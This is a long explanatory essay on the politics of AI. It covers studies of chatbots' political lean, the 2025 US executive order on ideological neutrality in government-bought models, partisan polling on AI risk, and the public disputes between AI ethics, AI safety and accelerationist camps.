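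Castelo and Ward then tried to use moral foundations to change conservatives' minds. According to moral foundations theory, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh loyalty, authority and purity more equally with those two. Kim and Jesiek (2023) surveyed 515 engineers in 2020 for *Political Ideologies and Moral Foundations of Engineering Professionals in the United States* and found that the engineers' moral foundations substantially explained their political ideology. So an argument for medical AI that appeals to purity, for example by promising fewer diseased and infected people, might persuade conservatives better than one about equal access to care.

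Conservatives were no more supportive after reading arguments that appealed to purity than after reading other arguments. In the fourth study, they responded about equally to the purity argument and the alternative, while liberals were less supportive after reading the one about purity. In the fifth, 188 conservatives read a case based either on purity, tradition and loyalty or on fairness and care. Average support was 6.23 after the first and 6.26 after the second. Moral foundations may help predict a person's politics but may not offer a way to change what that person wants from a machine.

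### The political lean of chatbots

A company that makes a chatbot can't avoid left-right politics the way a carmaker mostly can, because people ask chatbots about taxes, abortion and immigration. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) tested seven large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They first asked each model to rank the five moral foundations by importance in its own ethical reasoning. All seven put care first and fairness second.

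Neuman and colleagues then gave the models a dozen political questionnaires. One was a Pew Research Center index that offers a liberal and a conservative answer on each of ten issues and is scored from −10 to +10. The typical American scores around zero. ChatGPT gave the liberal answer on all ten issues, and Perplexity leaned liberal on nine. Meta's model scored zero. The researchers also asked each model to estimate how a typical politically active American would answer, then averaged the gap between that estimate and the model's own answers across the questionnaires. On this measure, ChatGPT and Perplexity were furthest to the left. Claude and DeepSeek leaned left moderately, and Mistral's and Meta's models did so modestly. Google's Gemini had no measurable left lean.

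The researchers used a model to estimate the political centre, which is an odd method, but the overall pattern was nearly the same when they used the midpoint of each scale instead. A bigger weakness is that a questionnaire shows how a model answers questionnaires, and someone who asks for help with a tax return may never encounter the lean. Other researchers have looked at what models write. In 2023, Robert McGee asked ChatGPT for limericks about politicians, and it tended to produce kind ones about liberals and unkind ones about conservatives. Neuman and colleagues found a dozen papers from 2022 to 2025 that reported a left lean and none that reported the contrary. Newer versions have since replaced the models in all of these studies.

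Where the lean comes from matters for the question of whose values a model reflects. Neuman and colleagues attribute it to several things:

- The training text comes disproportionately from urban, educated, Western writers.
- Academic ethics mostly works with ideas close to care and fairness.
- Human raters reward answers that are inclusive and avoid harm.
- Companies train models to avoid controversy, and appeals to care and fairness rarely cause any.

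Neuman and colleagues conclude that models' political lean doesn't come from programmers' personal preferences, which would count against Selling's suggestion that employees' values shaped ChatGPT. But they also found that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a product, generally increased the lean. Company staff write the guidelines for that training and decide which answers count as harmful. They could move a model to the left without meaning to, by assuming everyone shares their sense of what is offensive.

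### What the US government requires

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order about the LLMs the US government buys. Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more measured. It applies only to government purchases and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market.

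The order sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Contracts must require both. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

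The order is less strict than its title suggests. Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. If Neuman and colleagues are right that models' leftward lean is mostly an unintended result of training, a model could score well to the left on every questionnaire without breaking the rule on intentional encoding.

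The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and told them to create a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. The instructions expire after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. In May 2026 guidance, the Department of Energy (2026) noted that agencies must include both principles in all new orders for LLMs.

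### Can a model be neutral?

The case for neutrality is strongest where people can check a model's behaviour without agreeing about politics. The order criticises an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Such pictures are inaccurate whatever one thinks of diversity. The order also describes a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races. Anyone can test for this, whatever their politics, by making the same request about different groups and checking whether the responses are consistent.

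There is also a reason to hold a chatbot to a higher standard than a newspaper columnist. Readers know that a columnist has opinions, and they can find another who disagrees. Millions of people may consult the same model, and if most of the popular models lean the same way, switching won't help them much in finding a different view.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as ideology. The order names only DEI as an example, and it includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among DEI's concepts. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race is partly a factual question that researchers can study. A model that reports evidence of discrimination might satisfy the first principle and draw complaints under the second. More generally, when the evidence favours one party's belief, an answer halfway between the parties will be wrong.

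The political centre isn't neutral either, because it differs between the United States and Germany and changes over time. A model tuned to the average American of 2025 would reproduce opinions that happened to be common in that country that year.

Neuman and colleagues object to calling a model's lean "bias". They reserve that word for prejudiced or closed-minded thinking, and argue that putting more weight on some moral principles than on others is an ordinary part of debate. The distinction is useful, because a model can favour higher taxes and still give a fair account of the case against them. They also suggest that LLMs may echo the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for society without knowing what position they will have in it. This is much less convincing, because the people who wrote a model's training text and rated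 its answers had positions in society to protect, even if the model has none. A conservative could also reasonably ask why an impartial judge would rank loyalty and authority as low as LLMs do.

A more modest kind of neutrality may be achievable, in which people of different politics accept a rule even though it reflects values. The equal-treatment hiring algorithm in the experiments by Lima and colleagues came close to this, since liberals and conservatives both approved of it. A chatbot could aim for the same by stating each side's best arguments and holding both to the same standard of evidence. But few people would want a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong, so someone has to decide which moral questions are still open, and that decision also depends on values.

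In US agencies, the staff who report objectionable outputs and the officials who judge their complaints now make part of that decision. A liberal and a conservative reading the same answer about hiring may disagree about whether there is anything to report. If most complaints come from one side, developers who want government contracts will learn that side's idea of neutrality.

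## How far does the public divide by party over the risks of AI?

Most Americans in both parties see risks in AI, but Democrats now worry about them more than Republicans do. In polls from 2026, the gap between the parties ranged from 1 to 24 percentage points, depending on the question. As recently as 2023, Republicans were clearly more worried. These polls cover ordinary adults rather than experts, and they record party rather than ideology.

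### How the question changes the gap

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties said "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans choosing it. That 22-point gap is too big to be chance. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample, and the margin for the gap would be roughly six points if each party supplied about 800 respondents.

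*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The same was true of protecting workers. Republicans gave higher priority than Democrats to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats gave higher priority to limiting environmental harm. The question may partly explain the agreement on human control, since the goal sounds as if it has no drawbacks. Few people would say that AI should escape human control, whatever they think of regulation.

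The parties differed most over how serious the risks are. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no party gap in the share of people who saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. The gap in the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults falls in between. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited.

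| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew, June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The same opinions could produce both the first and last rows, even though the rows seem to conflict. Suppose 53% of Democrats thought the risks very serious and another 32% thought them somewhat serious, while among Republicans the figures were 29% and 55%. The gap between the parties would be 24 points if we counted only "very serious", but one point if we counted both answers (85% against 84%). The parties would largely agree that the risks are at least somewhat serious, but differ on whether they are very serious.

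Asking people about the pace of AI development is different from asking whether they worry about its effects. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that people will overuse AI and that it can make them lazy and cost them personal connections. But Opp said the speed of its development "doesn't really bother me".

The partisan gap over the pace of AI may have grown during 2026. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In YouGov's late July poll, the figures were 68% and 56%. The change in the gap could easily be chance. AP-NORC found a larger gap in September, but it used a different method.

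YouGov's figures also call for care because its respondents are volunteers who sign themselves up. Roser compared only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls of volunteers can go badly wrong. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Careless answers would tend to shrink the difference between the parties, though, so they are unlikely to explain a 24-point gap.

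### Human survival and the race with China

Roser reports that in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

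These figures show how many people gave each answer, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5%, a typical answer among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, could reasonably call it a real possibility and say they were concerned. So the polls don't show that the public expects a catastrophe, or even that it is more pessimistic than researchers.

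A Democrat and a Republican who agree about the risk of extinction could still disagree about slowing AI development, because one of them is more afraid of what China would do with a lead in AI. Politico's respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the United States might fall behind as a result, and Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead over China and other countries.

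Neither party has convinced voters that it can handle the problem. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped. Among adults, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October had similar results. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes its finding that most voters also want new regulations.

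### How the parties changed places

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021, so its results are the best available record of how views in each party have changed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives most of the earlier figures. The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate from Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025), which puts the gap between the parties at about 15 points.

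| Year | Democrats more concerned than excited | Republicans more concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% |

Concern rose by similar amounts in both parties between 2021 and 2023, the period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. After 2023, Democrats became ten points more concerned and Republicans ten points less, which turned a 13-point Republican lead in concern into a seven-point Democratic one. Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and changed the wording slightly afterwards, but it used the same wording for both parties in each year, so the change is unlikely to explain the reversal.

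Trust in government has a similar history. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while about a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) covers a February 2026 survey that asked specifically about confidence in the US government, and describes Democrats' greater doubt as a change. Democrats may both want stricter rules and doubt the people who would write them.

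Opinion of AI companies has also split by party. In the Axios Harris survey of corporate reputations, Democrats and Republicans viewed these companies about equally in 2024, but Democrats' views were far less favourable by 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

Castelo and Ward's finding that conservatives were warier of driverless cars and medical AI may not hold now, because it dates from 2021, when Republicans were also the more worried party in Pew's data. In Bao's survey of AI researchers in spring 2022, between Pew's first two readings in the table, conservatives saw slightly less risk than liberals. The political pattern among researchers therefore seems to have been the opposite of the public's at the time, although Pew asked about a general feeling and Bao asked about particular harms.

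### Local officials: similar forecasts, different policies

*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials of US counties, towns and townships, with 524 complete responses in 2022 and 504 from a new sample in 2023. The officials are not AI experts, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, but their answers show what local politicians in each party thought when the subject was still new to most of them.

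Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year. Among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The party gap halved, from 32 points to 16, although the difference between the two parties' changes was not statistically significant in Hatz and colleagues' model.

Party made little difference to what officials expected AI to do between 2025 and 2050. Hatz and colleagues asked them about 17 possible effects, including surveillance, lost jobs, misinformation and war between great powers. Party predicted answers on only two, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about both. But Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of 13 of the 15 policies in the survey.

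The table gives the average difference between Democrats and Republicans on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with characteristics such as age, gender and education held constant.

| Proposal | How much more Democrats supported it |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.3 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.1 |
| Bias audits for AI used in hiring and promotion | 0.8 |
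| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.7 |
| Rules to make deployed AI safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Stricter data privacy rules | None detected |

The public divides most by party over taxes and welfare, which the parties argued about long before anyone proposed them as a response to AI. The gaps over rules for AI itself are smaller but still clear.

Hatz and colleagues' survey of officials is better evidence than Dreksler and colleagues' later survey of researchers and the public that political differences are larger over policies than over forecasts. In the later survey, the forecasts were so scattered that a political difference could have gone unnoticed. In the survey of officials, the policy questions had less statistical power, because each official saw only five of the 15 policies but ten of the 17 possible effects. Party still predicted far more of the policy answers than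 of the answers about effects. Hatz and colleagues also adjusted for the large number of tests they ran. However, officials could answer "don't know" to many of the questions about effects, and the main analysis counted those answers as neutral, which could have hidden some disagreement.

The survey took place in 2023, under Joe Biden, so Republicans who were asked whether the government should regulate AI may have imagined a Democratic administration doing it. Democrats answering the same question today would have to imagine the Trump administration doing it.

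### Who gains and who loses

Beliefs about AI's economic effects may be more partisan than the officials' forecasts suggest. For *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in Public Opinion Quarterly, Sophie Borwein and four co-authors surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). They then used latent class analysis, which groups people by their pattern of answers rather than by traits such as age or income, and found four types of belief.

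One type of respondent expected AI to assist workers and bring consumers cheaper and better products. Another expected companies to save money by replacing workers, and consumers to suffer as well. These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Respondents who felt threatened favoured measures to delay or stop job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some automated systems. The optimists preferred to help workers adapt through education, retraining and financial support.

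Dolan reports that the beliefs line up with existing party preferences, and that Borwein and colleagues think politicians could exploit the division. That is plausible, but Dolan gives no figures for how closely beliefs and party match, and a single survey can't show which came first. Support for specific policies doesn't follow a simple pattern either. Retraining appealed to the optimists in this study, but among the local officials it appealed more to Democrats, who are now the more worried party. A politician who wanted to make AI a party issue would have to choose between promising to protect voters from the technology and promising to help them live with it, and both approaches have supporters on the left.

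### Do voters follow their leaders?

In political science, a party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about where the party stands. Most people have little time to study AI, and they can avoid that work by adopting the position of a leader they trust. People who distrust the leader may move the other way. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that on polarised issues, people tend to follow their own party's politicians and rely less on arguments about the issue itself. They warn that the same could happen with public opinion on AI.

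The reversal in Pew's figures fits this account. People's basic moral values change slowly, so they can hardly explain why Republicans were 13 points more worried than Democrats in 2023 and seven points less worried in 2026. The government did change between those years, and Trump's administration has favoured deregulation and national competitiveness in AI. Trump has also opposed slowing development because, he says, China would gain. The parties now differ on the pace of development and on competition with China, where Trump has taken a side, but they agree on keeping AI under human control, which hardly any politician opposes.

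But cues from party leaders can't fully explain public opinion on AI. Supporters of both parties became more worried between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president, which looks more like a response to the technology than to a leader. More than half of Republicans say AI is developing too fast, even though their president doesn't want it to slow down. Roughly three in ten supporters of each party think neither party is better equipped to handle AI, which gives them less reason to copy their own party's position.

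The same values might also produce a reversal if people come to see AI differently. A conservative who distrusted technology companies when they seemed close to Democrats might trust them more once they were working with a Republican administration. Another might have thought of AI as a threat to privacy in 2021 and as a contest with China in 2026.

An experiment could separate these explanations better than another poll. Researchers would ask all respondents whether AI development should slow down, but first tell a random half where Trump stands. If Republicans who heard his position were less willing to slow down than Republicans who hadn't, and Democrats who heard it were more willing than Democrats who hadn't, the differences would measure the effect of his cue. A voter who shares a leader's values may reasonably rely on that leader's judgement, but a gap that comes from cues could widen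 or reverse within a year or two if the leaders changed their minds.

### Outside the United States

If American opinion partly follows American leaders, the partisan pattern may differ in other countries. Where a left-wing government promotes AI as a source of growth, its supporters might be less worried than its opponents. Worry about jobs extends well beyond the United States. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports on a Pew survey of 37 countries that found pessimism about employment and economic inequality, and a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general. These overall results can't show whether left and right disagree within each country.

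The Canadian respondents in Borwein and colleagues' study come closest to testing whether the party divide extends beyond the United States, and Dolan describes the beliefs as matching existing political divides across North America. But Canada's economy is similar to the US economy. Dolan suggests that opinion could look very different in countries with stronger safety nets or different labour laws, where losing a job to a machine would harm a worker less. People there might still expect AI to replace workers but see less reason to stop it.

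## Why are disputes about AI described as left against right?

Voters can follow their party on AI only once someone has decided which side of the argument belongs to which party, and people disagree about that. A headline in The Washington Spectator linked the beliefs behind warnings of human extinction to "Silicon Valley's Rightward Turn". In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, linked many of the same people to the left, arguing that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with it.

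The labels "left" and "right" come mostly from arguments about power, such as whether companies, governments or the public should control AI, and who profits from it.

### How the two camps fell out

The dispute between the AI ethics and AI safety camps reached a wide audience in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later, four researchers whose work the letter cited replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that the letter focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation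 of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

One camp focuses on exploited workers and powerful corporations, which are familiar subjects for the left, and this makes the other camp look right-wing by contrast. But the surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists found hardly any conservatives, so the dispute began among people who mostly lean left.

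Bristow and colleagues collected accusations from both sides of the bitter dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. Critics in AI ethics say that wealthy, highly educated white men fear extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would affect them too. Safety researchers reply that the critics use insults instead of arguments, calling language models "spicy autocorrect" without asking what such models might become. Some compare working only on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

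Researchers in the safety and ethics camps also mostly publish separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the papers matched keywords from both subjects, and 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp, compared with about half that would be expected if people chose co-authors regardless of camp.

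That figure makes the field look more divided than it is. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had a mixed record across the two subjects. The published percentages are consistent only if the calculation excluded these people or assigned each of them to one side. The 51% may be too high, since one stray keyword can make an author "mixed", but it is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities. The links between researchers in the two camps are fragile, though, because 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of them.

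### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The main charge against the safety camp is partly a factual claim, so evidence can bear on it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed it from articles, blog posts and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
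- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to focus their proposals on systems that don't exist yet.

If it does all this, the argument runs, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues found the first effect poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion while warnings of extinction were spreading, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. Extra investment might also pay for work on present problems. Many academics and members of civil society signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction alongside executives, which counts against the claim that executives dominate the debate. One of those colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life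 Institute, whose letter set off the quarrel, so the assessment isn't neutral, but readers can check each step of the argument.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran an experiment to test whether frightening headlines about AI's future make people care less about its present harms. Across three online studies of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination, and some about benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

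*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes a post in which Hoes announced that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". Hoes had no obvious wish to help the safety camp.

The experiment answers the charge as it applies to members of the public, who can worry about two dangers at once. Critics are at least as worried about legislators, regulators and funders, who have to choose, since a grant for research on one danger can't also pay for research on the other. The AI Now Institute, a policy organisation critical of the industry, adds in *The AGI Mythology* that existential warnings make AI look more powerful than it is, encourage an arms race with China, and reduce the policy debate to whether AI should go faster or slower. A survey of newspaper readers couldn't test for effects on policy. That would require tracking budgets and bills over several years to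 see whether attention to one danger reduced attention to the other.

### The TESCREAL charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the four who answered the pause letter, has made a more personal accusation with the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the fear of it come from a family of ideologies. Torres made an acronym from their names, TESCREAL:

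- **Transhumanism** aims to use technology to give people radically greater abilities and much longer lives.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised form of transhumanism, in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that technological progress will outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI starts improving itself.
- **Cosmism** looks forward to people merging with machines and spreading through the universe.
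- **Rationalism** here means a community, formed around the website LessWrong, that tries to reason better.
- **Effective altruism** applies similar methods to the question of how to do the most good.
- **Longtermism** holds that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements share members and a vision of a "post-human" civilisation among the stars, which superintelligent AI would make possible. "Doomers" fear that the AI will kill everyone first, while "accelerationists" want to build it as fast as possible. Torres groups the two together, so the label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and wants AI development stopped, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants it to speed up.

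Torres and Gebru trace the movement to build AGI back to eugenics, a history meant to discredit it. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. On its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says her paper with Torres concludes that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement, whose members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

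Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share unusual assumptions, for instance that human minds aren't special and that the future will soon become very strange. But people can share assumptions without sharing a creed. Many effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a "TESCREAList", a criterion that is easy to meet because the movements overlap so much. Bristow and colleagues add that even the critics admit they don't know how many AI developers and researchers hold these beliefs.

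Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought AI was harmless would take that figure very seriously and might want to ban air travel for a while. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to cause extinction, so on this view their philosophy has little to do with the disagreement.

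Whether that is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, the expected toll is 400 million deaths, which is alarming even without considering future generations. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected toll is 800, and only someone who also counts the people who might live later would put AI ahead of many other causes. (Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Torres places in the family, has suggested that there could be 10<sup>58</sup> of them, living in computer simulations.) Most of the prominent worriers think the danger is substantial, so their concern depends much less on longtermism than it would if they thought the danger was tiny.

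### What a belief's origin can show

Even if the account of the ideological origins of concerns about AI risk were entirely true, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) uses the example of smoking. Nazi Germany restricted it, but the medical evidence that smoking is harmful doesn't depend on anyone's ideology.

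A claim's origins matter when people have no other way to judge it. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Genetic Fallacy* with the example of someone who can't check a chess computer's analysis and trusts its move because of how the machine works. Most people can't evaluate the reasoning behind a forecast of extinction either, so they rely on the forecaster, and it is fair for them to ask whether the forecaster would have said the same thing regardless of the evidence.

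Even then, discrediting a forecaster should only return people to their earlier estimate. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% might hear a warning from an expert whom they consider twice as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 9.5%. If they later learn that the expert's ideology would have produced the warning either way, they should go back to 5%, not to zero, because the expert's bias isn't evidence of safety.

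Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. In the abstract of their paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test one as undefined as AGI. If so, nobody can show that AGI is safe. Many safety researchers would agree and would cite this as a reason to worry.

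### The accelerationist charge

Accelerationists criticise the safety camp from the other direction, for wanting too much regulation. In a 2023 podcast interview, Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the debate to Prohibition (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). The "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining America, and the "bootleggers" stood to get rich from a ban. In his account, the Baptists of AI are worried researchers, and the bootleggers are big companies that want "a government-protected cartel", with rules so expensive that start-ups and open-source developers can't compete. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

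That October, Andreessen extended the attack in a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) describes as showing a "libertarian-ish aversion to regulation". He called impeding AI "a form of murder" because AI could save lives. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes his list of names used by a campaign "against technology and against life". The list puts the two quarrelling camps on the same side, with "existential risk" appearing alongside "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

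Two years later, David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the same charge. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

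Regulatory capture does happen, and one can look for it by asking who would have to obey a rule and who supports it. California's SB 53, the law at the centre of this dispute, requires more transparency from leading AI laboratories, so start-ups have little to fear from it. If the big companies were building a cartel, they should have supported the bill, but Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to do so. This is evidence against the cartel theory for this law, but a licensing scheme with heavy paperwork could still work just as Andreessen fears.

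The accusers have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing open models. When Confino asked the firm which "big companies" Andreessen meant, a spokesperson declined to give examples. None of this makes Andreessen wrong, just as the history of eugenics doesn't make Yudkowsky wrong.

The two charges are also hard to reconcile. Critics in AI ethics say that talk of extinction helps companies escape regulation, while accelerationists say that it has produced far too much regulation. Both could be partly right if legislators passed rules about future catastrophes and neglected rules about hiring algorithms. But a company can't easily be using the same fear both to avoid regulation and to bring it about, so anyone who believes both charges should be able to say which laws they mean.

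### Who crossed party lines?

Bristow and colleagues make the main case against sorting people into two camps. They list questions on which views vary independently, such as whether open models are dangerous and whether a race between countries is inevitable. Some groups, including accelerationists, security professionals and open-source developers, fit neither camp. Both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. As of September 2024, Bristow and colleagues thought party politics hadn't entirely taken over the dispute. They warned that it could, since people whose opinions all line up with one group find it easier to stereotype their opponents and harder to trust them.

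Events since then have tested that judgement, beginning with a fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is known as pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Trump administration and many technology companies supported this provision. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, through an amendment led by Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell. Blackburn wanted to keep state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then one of Trump's best-known allies in the House, objected that the provision violated states' rights.

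There was less agreement than the 99 votes suggest. Once the measure was clearly going to fail, its supporters had no reason to keep backing it, and even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. But the Republicans who defeated it were real dissenters. In December 2025 Trump tried another approach, an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that an executive order can't override a state's legislation, and continued to pursue his own AI rules.

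The second test came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

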